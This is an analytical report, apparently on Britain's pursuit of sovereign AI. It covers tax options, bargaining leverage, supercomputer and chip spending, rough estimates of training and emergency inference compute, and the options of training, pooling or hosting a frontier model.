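Britain can collect some tax from foreign companies without owning them. Its digital services tax takes 2% of the revenue that large technology companies earn from British users. It raised £944 million in 2025–26, up 17% in a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Companies Pay £944 Million in UK Digital Services Taxes* (2026). The tax covers social media, search engines and online marketplaces but, as TaxWatch points out, not cloud data services. Extending it to the hypothetical AI service would raise £20 million, less than half the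 corporation tax that a British supplier would pay.

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a progressive think tank, has looked at taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. It saw two difficulties, according to The National's *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump* (2026): foreign developers would have to let Britain audit them continuously, and a tax that only Britain imposed would disadvantage British service companies.

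Kendall gave the largest figure for the gains from ownership. She expected the world market for AI chips to reach a trillion dollars in the early 2030s, and said that a 5% share would bring Britain $50 billion in revenue and tens of thousands of well-paid jobs. She gave no reason to expect 5%, so her figure is best read as an ambition. Arm, the most successful chip designer Britain has produced, had revenue of about $4 billion in the year to March 2025. British chip designers also have to pay foreign factories to make their chips, so not all of the $50 billion would be profit.

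The most quoted figure on the other side measures the benefit of using AI, whoever owns it. The International Monetary Fund estimated that widespread adoption could raise British productivity by up to 1.5% a year, worth about £47 billion in extra output, according to *Where does the UK go next in the global AI race*, by the consultancy FGS Global. The £47 billion is the top of the range, but it shows how expensive it could be to make people use worse tools. If a policy of buying British reduced that figure by a tenth, the country would lose £4.7 billion of output a year, more than nine times the original Sovereign AI Fund. Neither figure measures what Britain would gain by owning a model instead of renting one, which ministers need to know before they spend £20 billion.

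Money spent on owning AI capability could be spent on other things. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) predicts that the gains from cheap AI will depend less on which models Britain can use than on whether it has the electricity, grid connections, factories and laboratories to use them. Britain has Europe's highest energy costs for training AI, according to ai@cam, so a pound buys less training there than elsewhere in Europe. The analyst firm Forrester considers national frontier models often unrealistic and unnecessary, as Computer Weekly reported in *Reeves speaks up about UK sovereign AI*. Nick Clegg, the former deputy prime minister and Meta executive, called the whole sovereignty debate "slightly dishonest".

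Subsidies can also keep weak companies in business. ai@cam mentions Tract, which closed after two years and whose founders blamed a British market "too small, fragmented, and resistant to change". They may have been right, but founders of failed companies often blame the market, and an official choosing which companies to support can't easily tell a good product that lacks customers from a poor one.

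One safeguard is to treat the extra cost of a British product as an insurance premium. Suppose a British tool costs a department £2 million a year more than an equally good American one and would save it £10 million in a long cut-off. On those figures alone, it is worth buying only if the department expects such a cut-off at least once every five years. Benefits to British industry would have to justify any extra cost that the insurance value doesn't cover, which would at least make the subsidy visible.

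The government could also stop foreigners from buying promising companies. The National Security and Investment Act 2021, passed after Google bought DeepMind, allows ministers to block a sale or attach conditions to it. Frequent use of this power would discourage investment in British start-ups, because investors put money in partly in the hope of selling, and they would fear that ministers might forbid the best offer.

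If the main worry is that foreigners will collect the profits, the state could buy shares. In the IPPR paper *Acceleration is not a strategy*, Powell and Jung (2026) suggest using sovereign AI funds to give the public a stake in AI's gains. Such a fund could hold American shares as well as British ones. It would not keep a hospital's software running, but it could spread its risks much more widely than a fund limited to British companies.

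### Testing as a form of control

Some people think arguments about ownership miss a more basic kind of control, the ability to verify what a system does. A ministry that owns a system but cannot tell when it will fail has to rely on the supplier's word. *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a guest article for the technology trade body techUK, therefore includes independent verification in its definition of sovereignty.

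This matters most in defence, because the Ministry of Defence has more than 400 AI projects under way and a wrong answer can kill someone. Suppose the ministry is considering software that picks out military vehicles in drone footage. Its testers would first try to fool the software, perhaps with painted decoys or netting. Next they would give it footage unlike its training images, such as snow instead of desert. Finally they would compare its confidence with its accuracy. If the software reports 95% confidence but is right only 70% of the time, an officer who trusts it will make bad decisions. The ministry could then limit its use to clear weather, require a second check or refuse to buy it.

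techUK's contributor draws the lesson from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in February 2026. Anthropic said that current AI was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the US government disagreed. The American military faced losing a system that it used across its operations. It had no adequate substitute and no independent way to evaluate the system. The contributor calls this a failure of assurance, the trade's word for such testing, and wants Britain to fund assurance as critical national infrastructure.

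That diagnosis explains only part of the problem. Good tests might have settled whether the model was reliable enough for a weapon, but they could not have replaced the model if Anthropic had withdrawn it. Testing helps with a cut-off mainly by showing in advance whether a fallback is good enough to use. The proposal would also bring work to companies that sell assurance, some of which techUK represents.

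AISI also needs developers' cooperation to test closed models. A developer can change a model after the tests, so a buyer needs the right to keep the tested version. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) in Cambridge warns that Britain may lack the power to audit AI systems at all without sovereignty over data and infrastructure. For defence, the practical answer is to make inspection and advance notice of changes a condition of every purchase. The ministry can insist on this with foreign and British suppliers alike, as long as it is willing to buy elsewhere.

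### Whether Britain has leverage

The committee's July report criticised the government's reliance on leverage, according to Computer Weekly. Kendall had listed Britain's strengths but had not said how easily others could manage without them. A strength is useful in a dispute only if the other side cannot soon replace it, the British government can withhold it, and withholding it would hurt Britain less than giving way.

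The usual examples are Taiwan, which makes nearly all advanced AI chips, and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing them. Howl compared ASML's position to control of the Strait of Hormuz. Britain has nothing as hard to replace. The table gives a rough judgement of what it does have.

| British strength | How soon others could replace it | Whether ministers could withhold it |
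|---|---|---|
| Arm's processor designs | Years for new products; rival designs exist | Perhaps, through export controls, but the Japanese group SoftBank controls Arm |
| Chips from British start-ups | At once, since few customers depend on them yet | There is little to withhold so far |
| AISI's tests of frontier models | Months; American evaluators do similar work | Yes, but Britain would learn less about the models it uses |
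| NHS records | Hard to replace for some medical research | Yes, for new projects |
| AI researchers | Gradually, by hiring them | No, because they are free to leave |

Arm looks like Britain's strongest source of leverage, but an embargo on its chip designs would work slowly. Customers who already have a design could keep using it while they moved to a rival, and they would be unlikely to come back. The main processors that train AI models are Nvidia's own designs. Britain would damage one of its best companies, along with smartphone makers worldwide, before it seriously hurt an American AI developer.

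NHS records are more promising. Chatham House calls public data "a potentially decisive asset", but adds that fragmented systems and a lack of public trust have kept it inaccessible. Britain barely supplies this data now, so it can't threaten to withdraw it. Once the records are usable, it could offer supervised access in exchange for something it wants, and do so before any quarrel starts. Patients might object to ministers bargaining with their records, and Britain couldn't make the offer without their trust.

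Applications, which IPPR's Roa Powell sees as Britain's main advantage, are a good way to earn money but give Britain little leverage. An American customer who lost a British legal or medical tool could usually find another, while the tool's British maker might lose access to the American model it runs on.

Britain may also lack the nerve to withhold a technology it controls. It has stood up to Washington over its own laws, keeping its digital services tax and banning under-16s from social media despite American objections. Withholding a technology would be a bigger step, because the United States could respond by restricting frontier models, cloud services or chips, and Britain would probably run out of alternatives first. Even ASML's monopoly did not make the Netherlands independent of American policy. When Washington pressed the Dutch government to keep the company's most advanced machines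 from China, the government complied.

Henry Farrell, a political scientist who studies how states use economic networks as weapons, nevertheless advises smaller countries to look for "at least a medium-sized cudgel", but his first recommendation to Martin was to build some redundancy and find alternative suppliers. That order suits Britain because a fallback works even when the other side does not care what Britain withholds. Powell and Jung add that leverage is only worth having if governments use it to shape AI, and they find that part of the agenda underdeveloped. British ministers have not yet said publicly what they would demand.

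Britain would have more to bargain with as part of a group. Chatham House recommends pooling demand and technology with allies, and Kendall wanted Britain and its allies to invest jointly in areas where they shared an advantage. A coalition that included the Netherlands could threaten to withhold something that no American company can replace for years. But the Dutch would be risking their most valuable company over a British dispute, and they would want to know what Britain would risk for them.

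## Building computing power that Britain controls

A fallback works even when Britain has nothing to bargain with, but somebody has to build the machines first. Britain hosts about forty times as much AI computing capacity as it controls, so most of the servers in the country might stop working in a cut-off. To control more capacity, a government has to make several decisions, any of which can undo the others if made carelessly: where to put the machines, how to power them, which chips to buy, who will own and maintain the machines, whose software will manage them, and who may use them in a crisis.

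Ministers have set themselves an easier target than control. In the UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), sovereignty in practice means capacity "physically located in the UK and strategically aligned with our national goals". An American company's data centre in Slough could meet that description even if the company locked out every British customer.

### Site and power

A British site puts the machines under British law and within reach of British engineers, but it needs a lot of electricity. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) estimates that Britain needs 6 gigawatts (GW) of AI data centres by 2030 to protect its national interest. The roadmap gave the same figure a year earlier as a forecast of demand, and said this was three times the capacity then available.

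The government hopes to get much of this from AI Growth Zones, areas where it helps developers get land, planning permission and power for very large data centres. It wants several sites of at least 500 megawatts (MW) and one of more than a gigawatt. Private companies are paying for them. The Lanarkshire zone secured £300 million in August 2026, when the American computer maker Dell set up a Scottish base, according to the Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026). Foreign-owned data centres count towards the 6 GW in the same way as British-owned ones.

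Britain is building data centres slowly. Researchers at Science Works found that only 13% of planned capacity was under construction and more than two-fifths had no announced tenants, as Koopman (2026) reports in *Healey's grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls*. Microsoft pulled out of a large site in Essex after delays in getting power. The Treasury admits in *Budget 2026* (HM Treasury, 2026) that the grid "has not kept pace with demand".

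The chancellor, John Healey, announced the covenant with the Budget in October. It offers strategic sites priority access to the grid if they meet tests on matters such as local jobs and water use. In exceptional cases, sites may generate their own electricity while they wait for a connection. Those that burn gas avoid the delay but become exposed to international fuel prices.

Slow grid connections are a serious problem for the 6 GW target but a much smaller one for sovereign compute. A £750 million supercomputer of the kind costed below would draw about 35 MW, or 0.6% of that target. An emergency system could also use several smaller sites that already have power. BT and the British company Nscale plan sovereign data centres at three existing BT sites, according to *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026). If ministers care most about control, sites like these should go ahead of larger foreign-owned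 ones in the grid connection queue.

### Chips

Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer in Bristol, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips. Zenith, which opened in Cambridge in June 2026, uses chips from AMD, another American company. Factories in Taiwan make the most advanced parts for both companies. Sceptics can fairly question whether supercomputers that rely on American chips are sovereign.

An export ban would not stop the chips already installed from working, but Britain would lose spare parts, software updates and the chance to expand. If 5% of the chips failed each year and nobody could replace them, about 4,600 would be left after three years, enough for a great deal of work. A store of spares would keep the number higher. However, the machine could stop working at once if it depended on software whose licence the supplier had to renew online, so buyers should insist on licences that don't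 expire.

The government is also buying British designs. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the government announced contracts worth £146.8 million with three companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai. The contracts come under an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy a product that is not yet on sale if it meets an agreed specification. Lumai's processors calculate with light. OLIX is designing a family of chips that each handle a different part of running a model.

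This is a sensible way to support a young company, because the government is paying for a product that has to beat the best current hardware. But the state's Sovereign AI Fund has also invested in Fractile and OLIX. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026) announced the OLIX investment in August. A government that owns shares in its supplier has a reason to be lenient when the chips arrive late or run slowly, so somebody independent should test them.

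Designing chips in Britain doesn't end the country's dependence on foreign factories. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) concedes that leading-edge manufacturing is concentrated in a few places and hard for small companies to use. It offers these companies a network of trusted manufacturing partners. A British chip would give the country a useful alternative if Nvidia could no longer sell to it. But a war over Taiwan could stop deliveries of both British-designed and American-designed chips, and then only chips already in Britain would help.

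### Owners, software and staff

Public ownership gives the best protection against a supplier deciding to withdraw access. Isambard-AI and Zenith belong to the AI Research Resource, a group of public machines for researchers, start-ups and government bodies. The UK government intends to expand it with both its own supercomputers and rented cloud capacity, and may let private partners run some of the machines. It says it will keep strategic control. But if an American cloud company supplied a fifth of the total, Britain could lose that fifth in a cut-off, even though official figures would have counted it as national capacity.

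A partnership with a private company can still be sovereign if the contract lets the state take over the machines, along with the passwords and technical documents, when the partner stops the service. The contract should also cover the sale of the partner, because a British operator that meets every condition in 2027 could be bought by an American company in 2028.

The control plane, the software that manages users and jobs, is easier to overlook because users rarely see it. The roadmap includes AIRRPORT, a single website through which people will submit work to any machine in the research resource. If AIRRPORT or its login system ran on a foreign cloud, one suspended account could shut users out of every machine. Smaller dependencies are harder to find. A job might download software from an American website each time it starts, or a storage system might need the manufacturer's remote approval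 after a repair. The simplest way to find them is to disconnect a machine from foreign networks for a few days and see what stops working.

A supercomputer also needs people who can replace its parts and repair its software. If only the supplier's engineers know how to do this, the supplier could disable the machine by withdrawing them, even without a control plane. An American export order could forbid them to help a foreign customer. The operator needs its own trained staff, spare parts and the authority to open the machines. Britain may be short of 10,400 chip designers and other semiconductor specialists by 2030, and most of the £80 million for skills in the hardware plan is for them rather than for people who run supercomputers.

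### What the government has promised and delivered

On 8 June 2026 Keir Starmer promised about £400 million for specialised AI chips, in the UK government's *Prime Minister’s speech at London Tech Week 2026* (2026). His government published the £1.1 billion hardware plan the same day. The £400 million is part of that £1.1 billion, although Reuters' *UK sets out $1.5 billion AI hardware plan with supercomputer, chip funding* (2026) described the plan as building on the £400 million, which makes the two sound separate. The plan includes £750 million for a new AI supercomputer. Of that, £400 million is for chips, including £150 million for the advance market commitment.

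The rest of the £1.1 billion is £120 million for developing hardware, £80 million for skills, £18 million for hardware security and up to £150 million that the British Business Bank will put into an investment fund run by Playground Global, an American firm. Part of the £150 million for chips was also old, because Starmer's government had already announced £100 million for the scheme in November 2025, according to TechRepublic's *UK Budget 2025* (2025).

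The supercomputer money is probably not new either, although the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* calls it new. In July 2025 the roadmap promised more than £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030, including about £750 million for a phase beginning in 2027. The supercomputer announced in June 2026 belongs to the same programme, costs the same amount and is due in the same year.

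A second, separate £750 million supercomputer will go to Edinburgh and mainly do scientific simulation, such as climate modelling. It was due to start work in early 2027 under the roadmap, but in June 2026 the government had not yet invited bids to build it.

| Commitment | Amount | Overlap with other sums | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, announced 2023 | £225 million | Separate | Running |
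| Zenith upgrade, Cambridge | £36 million | Part of the research resource | Running since June 2026 |
| Research resource expansion, July 2025 | Over £1 billion | Probably includes the AI supercomputer | Due by 2030 |
| Edinburgh supercomputer, 2025 | Up to £750 million | Separate | No tender by June 2026 |
| Hardware plan, June 2026 | £1.1 billion, public and private | Includes the next two rows | Over £300 million "delivered" |
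| AI supercomputer, June 2026 | £750 million | Inside the hardware plan | Due in 2030 |
| Specialised chips, June 2026 | £400 million | Inside the AI supercomputer | £146.8 million under contract |
| AI Growth Zones | £28 billion of private investment | Separate | Sites at different stages |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £500 million, plus £60 million in October 2026 | Separate; buys stakes in companies | Investing |

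"Delivered" needs careful reading in the Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026), published on 8 December. The government's examples include the £146.8 million of chip contracts, a £48 million commitment to skills and £35 million in calls for research proposals. Some of this money has already paid for bursaries for 700 undergraduates. But awarding a chip contract does not yet provide a working machine, and the government had planned to award these contracts in the summer. It said only that it was "advancing" its commitment to the AI supercomputer.

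The October Budget added more for protection against AI than for computing power. HM Treasury set aside £165 million for biosecurity, £120 million for AISI and £130 million for two cyber-defence programmes. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) put the total for AI safety and British technology companies at more than £700 million. The biosecurity money will pay for a national security laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits for their models. The laboratory will therefore rely from the start on the kind of service that Britain lost in June.

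### How much training £750 million would buy

Developers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. To estimate what a computer can manage, multiply its chips by their speed, by the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and by the time available:

training compute = chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

For the planned AI supercomputer, a rough calculation can use these assumptions:

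- The government spends the whole £750 million on one machine for training. This is generous, because the £400 million for specialised chips includes at least £150 million for chips that only run models.
- A pound buys $1.34, the rate Reuters used in June, so the budget is about $1 billion.
- Each chip costs $75,000 once installed, including its share of the servers, network and cooling. As a check, the cloud company Nebius has promised about £1.7 billion to bring its British capacity to 65 MW. At 2 kilowatts a chip, that would be about $70,000 each.
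- Each chip performs 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, roughly the speed of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.
- Utilisation is 40%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.
- The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds.

The budget then buys about 13,300 chips:

13,300 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.15 × 10²⁶ operations

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that Elon Musk's company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 in 2025. The British machine would need 14 months to do the same amount of computation. The computation used in frontier training runs had been growing at least fourfold a year, so a run in late 2026 might use around 3 × 10²⁷ operations. That figure is an extrapolation, because the leading companies no longer publish theirs.

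| Machine or training run | Operations |
|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, all chips for 100 days | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| AI supercomputer, with only £350 million spent on training, for 100 days | 5.4 × 10²⁵ |
| AI supercomputer, with all £750 million spent on training, for 100 days | 1.15 × 10²⁶ |
| Whole AI Research Resource at its 2030 target, for 100 days | 3.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 (2025), estimated | 5 × 10²⁶ |
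| Frontier run in late 2026, extrapolated | 3 × 10²⁷ |

The government's figures look more impressive because it uses a different unit. It put the research resource at 21 "AI exaFLOPS" in 2025, or 21 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, and wants 420 by 2030. Nearly all of the 21 came from Isambard-AI. Dividing the 21 exaFLOPS by Isambard-AI's 5,400 chips gives 3.9 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, close to the highest speed Nvidia advertises, which relies on 8-bit arithmetic and a shortcut that skips zeros. In ordinary 16-bit training, the chip's top speed is about a quarter of that. The table uses the lower speed and assumes that the 2030 target counts operations in the same way as the 2025 figure.

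More favourable assumptions don't close the gap. If chips cost half as much and the developers trained in 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed, the British training run would grow fourfold to 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, still fewer than Grok 4 used. Waiting until 2030 would make computing cheaper, but developers in other countries would get better chips too. If a pound bought three times as much computing by then and frontier runs only doubled in size each year after 2025, the frontier run of 2030 would still be nearly 50 times larger than the British one.

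Developers also use a lot of compute on experiments and failed attempts before the final training run, and other researchers would want the machine during those 100 days. It could train smaller or specialised models, such as the coding model Cosine is planning, but £750 million isn't enough for Britain to compete at the frontier.

### Keeping the machines current

Computers of this kind age quickly. In July 2025 the UK government said most of its public research systems would reach the end of their lives within 18 months. Without a replacement, the government will have an obsolete AI supercomputer by 2035. If the machine lasted five years, replacing it would cost an average of £150 million a year at today's prices, half of what the government expects to invest in the whole research resource in 2029.

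It also has to pay for electricity. The machine would draw about 35 MW, based on 13,300 chips at 2 kilowatts each plus 30% for cooling and other overheads (the limit the covenant sets for new data centres). At an assumed £200 per megawatt-hour, that would cost £61 million a year. Replacement and electricity together come to £211 million a year, before staff costs. That is £1.81 per hour of chip use if the machine is always busy, and £3.62 if it is busy half the time.

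Foreign-owned data centres can often charge less, because their owners buy chips in very large quantities and fill idle hours with other customers' work. The government should take the cheaper offer for most uses. It has no reason to pay extra for sovereign compute to summarise planning applications, for example, because that work can wait three weeks. The extra cost makes sense for services that can't wait, and it falls if researchers use the sovereign compute in normal times.

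They probably would. In three months, start-ups sent more than 200 applications for a total of over 67 million hours of chip time, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI could supply about 47 million hours in a year if it did nothing else. But the start-ups were applying for free, publicly funded chip time, while the data centres need tenants who will pay commercial rates. The applications therefore don't necessarily contradict Science Works, one of whose authors suggested that demand for British compute might be low.

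Hazell, who works for the Bristol centre that runs Isambard-AI, reports that the start-up Doubleword runs models there for 90–95% less than other leading providers. If the figure is right, it is a good sign for a public fallback, but a fair comparison would have to include what taxpayers spent on the chips.

### Enough computing power for an emergency

Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, takes far less compute than training one. Britain would need about 350,000 of the chips in the calculation above, costing $26 billion, to complete the frontier training run extrapolated for late 2026 in 100 days. The compute needed to run an emergency service depends on how many people use it and how heavily.

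If 100,000 people in hospitals, emergency services and critical ministries each needed an AI assistant to process a million tokens in an eight-hour working day, together they would use about 3.5 million tokens a second. An open-weight model that uses 50 billion of its weights for each token would need about 100 billion operations per token, two for each of those weights. An Isambard-AI chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but inference might run at only a tenth of that speed because the chip spends so long fetching weights from memory. Each chip would then handle 1,000 tokens a second, so the service would need 3,500 chips. Adding 50% for busy hours and breakdowns brings the total to about 5,200, nearly all the chips in Isambard-AI.

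Britain already has that many chips. The estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, because nobody has published a count of critical users and some tasks use far more tokens than others. Even three times as many chips would be less than a twentieth of those needed for the frontier run.

Inference is also easier to arrange than training. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, so they must be close together on a fast network. An emergency service can be split among ten sites, each with several complete copies of the model, so losing one site would slow the service without stopping it. With half the planned capacity, the service could still reach the most urgent half of its users, whereas a training run stopped halfway may not produce a useful model. Older chips stay useful for longer in inference, and the British chips that the government has ordered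 are designed for it.

But the chips have other users. Researchers already fill Isambard-AI, and the UK government has guaranteed shares of the research resource to AISI and to companies backed by the Sovereign AI Unit. It has also promised to use the resource quickly in crises, including public health threats and security emergencies. These promises would conflict in a cut-off. AISI might be testing the model that caused the alarm while a hospital wanted the same chips to keep its cyber defences running.

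Ministers should settle who gets priority for computing power before an emergency. They need to name the official who can declare one, rank the services that get compute, and decide how soon researchers must save their work and free up capacity. An hour might be reasonable for a research job that saves its progress regularly. The rules should also cover private data centres, through contracts that reserve capacity for the state at an agreed price. Otherwise, operators will be free to sell it to the highest bidder during the emergency.

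The hospital's software also has to be ready to use the machines. Staff need accounts, the model has to be on the disks, and patient data needs a lawful and secure route to Bristol. A few hospitals and ministries could rehearse each year by switching to British-controlled machines for a day, which would show whether these arrangements work and how many chips the country needs.

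## Obtaining a frontier model: train one, share one or host one

British-controlled machines help in a cut-off only if they have a good model to run. Britain could train one itself, build one with other middle powers, persuade a foreign developer to let it run a copy of a closed model, or download an open-weight model. All four routes put a model's weights on British machines, but they differ in how capable the model is, what it costs, how soon it arrives, and who could still stop Britain from using it or getting the next version.

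### A British-trained model

The best-known British attempt is Lumen Sovereign, from the London start-up Cosine. Cosine had raised just $8 million from investors when it announced its coalition of backers in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Britain’s Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE*. The coalition includes BAE Systems, BT, HSBC, Lloyds and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI. Vodafone Business joined in July, according to Mobile News' *Vodafone backs AI platform to keep government data off foreign systems*. The Welsh Government is supplying data and expertise to improve the model's Welsh, according to Stubbs (2026) in *Welsh Government partners with AI firm to advance Welsh-language AI*.

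The companies have signed memoranda of understanding to help define the model's uses and security requirements, but have not signed contracts to buy it. The London Stock Exchange Group, another member, said in *Building sovereign AI capability through trusted partnerships* (2026) that firms should be able to choose the technology providers that best meet their needs.

Cosine has a budget of 500,000 chip-hours on Isambard-AI, enough to use the whole computer for about four days. On the assumptions used earlier for British supercomputers, that is roughly 7 × 10²³ operations, about one seven-hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. The chip time would be worth between £0.9 million and £1.8 million.

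Yet Lumen is supposed to have a trillion weights. Cosine plans to get there by "upcycling" a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of the model's many sub-networks, or experts. Upcycling usually means copying trained experts, adding more of them and continuing the training. The larger model starts with what the smaller one had learned, which saves a great deal of computing. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, needed about 2.8 million hours on similar chips to train V3, a smaller model than Lumen, from scratch in 2024.

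The Next Web, however, reported Cosine as saying it would build Lumen from scratch rather than fine-tune an open-source model. Both accounts could be true if Cosine trained the starting model itself, but its announcement did not name that model. A defence buyer should ask where the starting weights came from. If they came from someone else, nobody could take Lumen away from its holders, but the holders might inherit licence terms or hidden flaws.

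Cosine has not yet published test results for Lumen. It first aimed to deliver the model in late 2026. In *The Sovereign Frontier Model*, which still calls the model "planned", Cosine now promises coalition members early access in the last quarter of 2026 and a commercial launch in the first quarter of 2027. A smaller version with 200 billion weights is due at the same time, according to Cosine's *Sovereign AI you control*. Cosine's coding models, however, have beaten those of OpenAI and Anthropic on independent benchmarks for two years, according to The Next Web.

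Lumen may therefore be a good specialised model. A third of its training is for software engineering, and much of the rest is for work such as testing cyber defences and investigating money-laundering alerts. Its likely cost is close to the single-digit millions of dollars that Woodward and Rogoyski give for adapting an open-weight model to national needs. They cite projections of $1 billion to $3 billion for each frontier model in late 2027.

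BAE Systems' *Why the UK needs its own ‘Frontier’ AI model* (2026) presents the defence case. Robert Merryweather, the company's technology director, argues that a model on British soil would keep working if an enemy cut undersea cables and satellite links, that British engineers could adapt it quickly to new threats, and that sensitive data would stay under British jurisdiction. Any capable model whose weights are on British machines would offer these benefits, wherever it was trained. Only Merryweather's remaining argument, that Britain would build up skills, requires training a model at home.

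BAE also has an interest in the outcome, because as a coalition member it can help shape a model trained on publicly funded computers. George Williamson, the head of the Turing Institute, made a similar argument in October, according to *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026). His institute also belongs to the coalition.

Woodward and Rogoyski make the serious argument that money alone does not buy the know-how of the leading laboratories. They also note that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continued, the £750 million supercomputer due in 2030 could train a model to match Grok 4 in less than a week. A practised British team could then build a respectable model, but it would still be well behind the frontier because Grok 4 would be five years old.

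### Whether copyright law forbids training

At Labour's 2026 conference, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that copyright made it "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model" in Britain, referring to models based on the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's leading systems. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he was explaining why he saw no need for a bill against superintelligence. He thought copyright law and shortages of electricity and data centres had effectively banned it already.

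John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the position. A developer may train on material that it owns or has licensed. If it copies other people's work without permission, they can sue it, but it is unlikely to have committed a crime. Buyers thought Narayan was describing how hard and expensive it is to license the enormous quantity of text that a frontier model needs. Narayan's government has given Cosine computing time to train what Cosine calls a frontier model.

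Civil liability could still do serious damage, because a court can order a company to stop infringing as well as to pay compensation. A British model that escaped American export controls might therefore be restricted by a British court. The courts have not settled how copyright law applies to training. The picture agency Getty Images dropped its training claim against Stability AI because it accepted that there was no evidence the training had taken place in Britain.

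A company that trains on Isambard-AI could not use that defence, because the computer is in Bristol. A British developer therefore faces more risk under British law than an American one that copies the same books in California and sells the finished model to British customers. Reducing that risk would help a British model more than another few days on Isambard-AI. Ministers could pay for a large licensed collection of text, or Parliament could create an exception for training, which many writers and musicians would oppose.

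### A model shared by middle powers

The Oxford Martin School researchers accept that a middle power is unlikely to reach the frontier alone. They propose that Britain, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea build advanced models in a consortium modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and Airbus, the aircraft maker. Their announcement does not specify how the countries would divide costs, hosting and votes, which CERN and Airbus divided differently.

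CERN's members contribute roughly in proportion to their national income, and each has one vote on its council. By the earlier estimate, the machine for a late-2026 frontier training run would cost about $26 billion. Britain has about a quarter of the five countries' combined output, so under CERN's rules it would pay about £4.9 billion and have a fifth of the votes. That is more than eight times the Sovereign AI Fund, but only a quarter of what Cosine's open letter asked the government to spend over five years.

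The Airbus partners held shares and divided the work. When British Aerospace joined in 1979, it took 20% and specialised in wings. An AI consortium could let one country prepare data and another run the tests, with each country's votes in proportion to its funding. This arrangement gives the largest contributors a reason to stay, but it tempts governments to demand work for their own companies even when another partner would do it better.

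The machine would be harder to divide, because training chips have to be close together. With cooling, it would need about 0.9 gigawatts of power. France has electricity to export, which makes it an obvious host, but Japan might object. The two countries were deadlocked for about 18 months over where to build ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, until Japan gave way in 2005 in return for extra jobs and contracts.

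A host country could also switch the machine off or seize it. To limit this power, each member should receive a full copy of the weights as soon as training ends, and keep enough chips at home to run it. A majority could then vote on the next model's budget or design, but couldn't take the current model away from any member. However, the members would have to guard five copies against theft, and one careless member could lose the whole investment for everyone.

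Poor coordination between partners has hurt similar European projects. In the 1960s Britain, France and West Germany each built one stage of the Europa rocket. The British stage worked well, but the complete rocket never put a satellite into orbit, partly because nobody had firm control of the whole design. Airbus lost about two years on its A380 because teams in Germany and France used incompatible versions of the same design software and the wiring did not fit.

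Britain has been an unreliable partner as well. Its government pulled out of Airbus in 1969, before the first aircraft flew. Britain later put about £1.2 billion into Galileo and lost its part in the encrypted government service when it left the European Union. A consortium agreement should let a departing member keep the weights it has paid for.

Even if the members cooperated well, they might be too slow. CERN switched on its first accelerator in 1957, four years after governments signed its convention. If frontier training runs kept growing fourfold a year, a machine designed to match the leaders would be 16 times too small after two years of negotiation and construction. Airbus could take three decades to catch Boeing because an airliner model sells for decades. The members would also have to buy some 350,000 chips, probably from American companies, and the US government could refuse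 to license the sale.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership in which allies and American companies would pool money to train frontier models. The partners would have much less trouble getting chips. But unless Britain received the weights, it would be helping to pay for models that the American government could withhold.

Allies could also cooperate more cheaply. Chatham House wants the Sovereign AI Fund to back British, European and Commonwealth groups that build open-source AI together. IPPR's *Locked in* argues that middle powers should pool their strengths so that others come to depend on them, while managing their own reliance on American frontier models. A group could start either approach for far less than £4.9 billion, and find out whether its members can work together before ordering 350,000 chips.

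### A foreign frontier model on British machines

The University of Surrey says its researchers' first recommendation is to deploy frontier AI locally rather than attempt the "impossible task" of making it in Britain. For sensitive work, the state would run licensed or open-weight models on infrastructure it controls. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost at tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A closed model such as Claude or GPT would give Britain the best capability available on the day of delivery.

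The developer may refuse to let Britain host its model. A closed model's weights are worth billions of dollars and fit on a few disks, so every additional site gives thieves another chance to steal them. A developer that serves its model over the internet can watch for misuse and tighten the guardrails after a jailbreak, as Anthropic did before Fable returned in July. It can do neither on a disconnected machine in Britain unless the British operator cooperates.

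The law is another obstacle. The Biden administration's export rules, since cancelled, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the act that authorised them is still in force. Shipping weights abroad is also much more clearly an export, in the ordinary sense, than answering questions over the internet. Washington has been wary even of British testers. IPPR says the US government asked laboratories to withhold new models from AISI.

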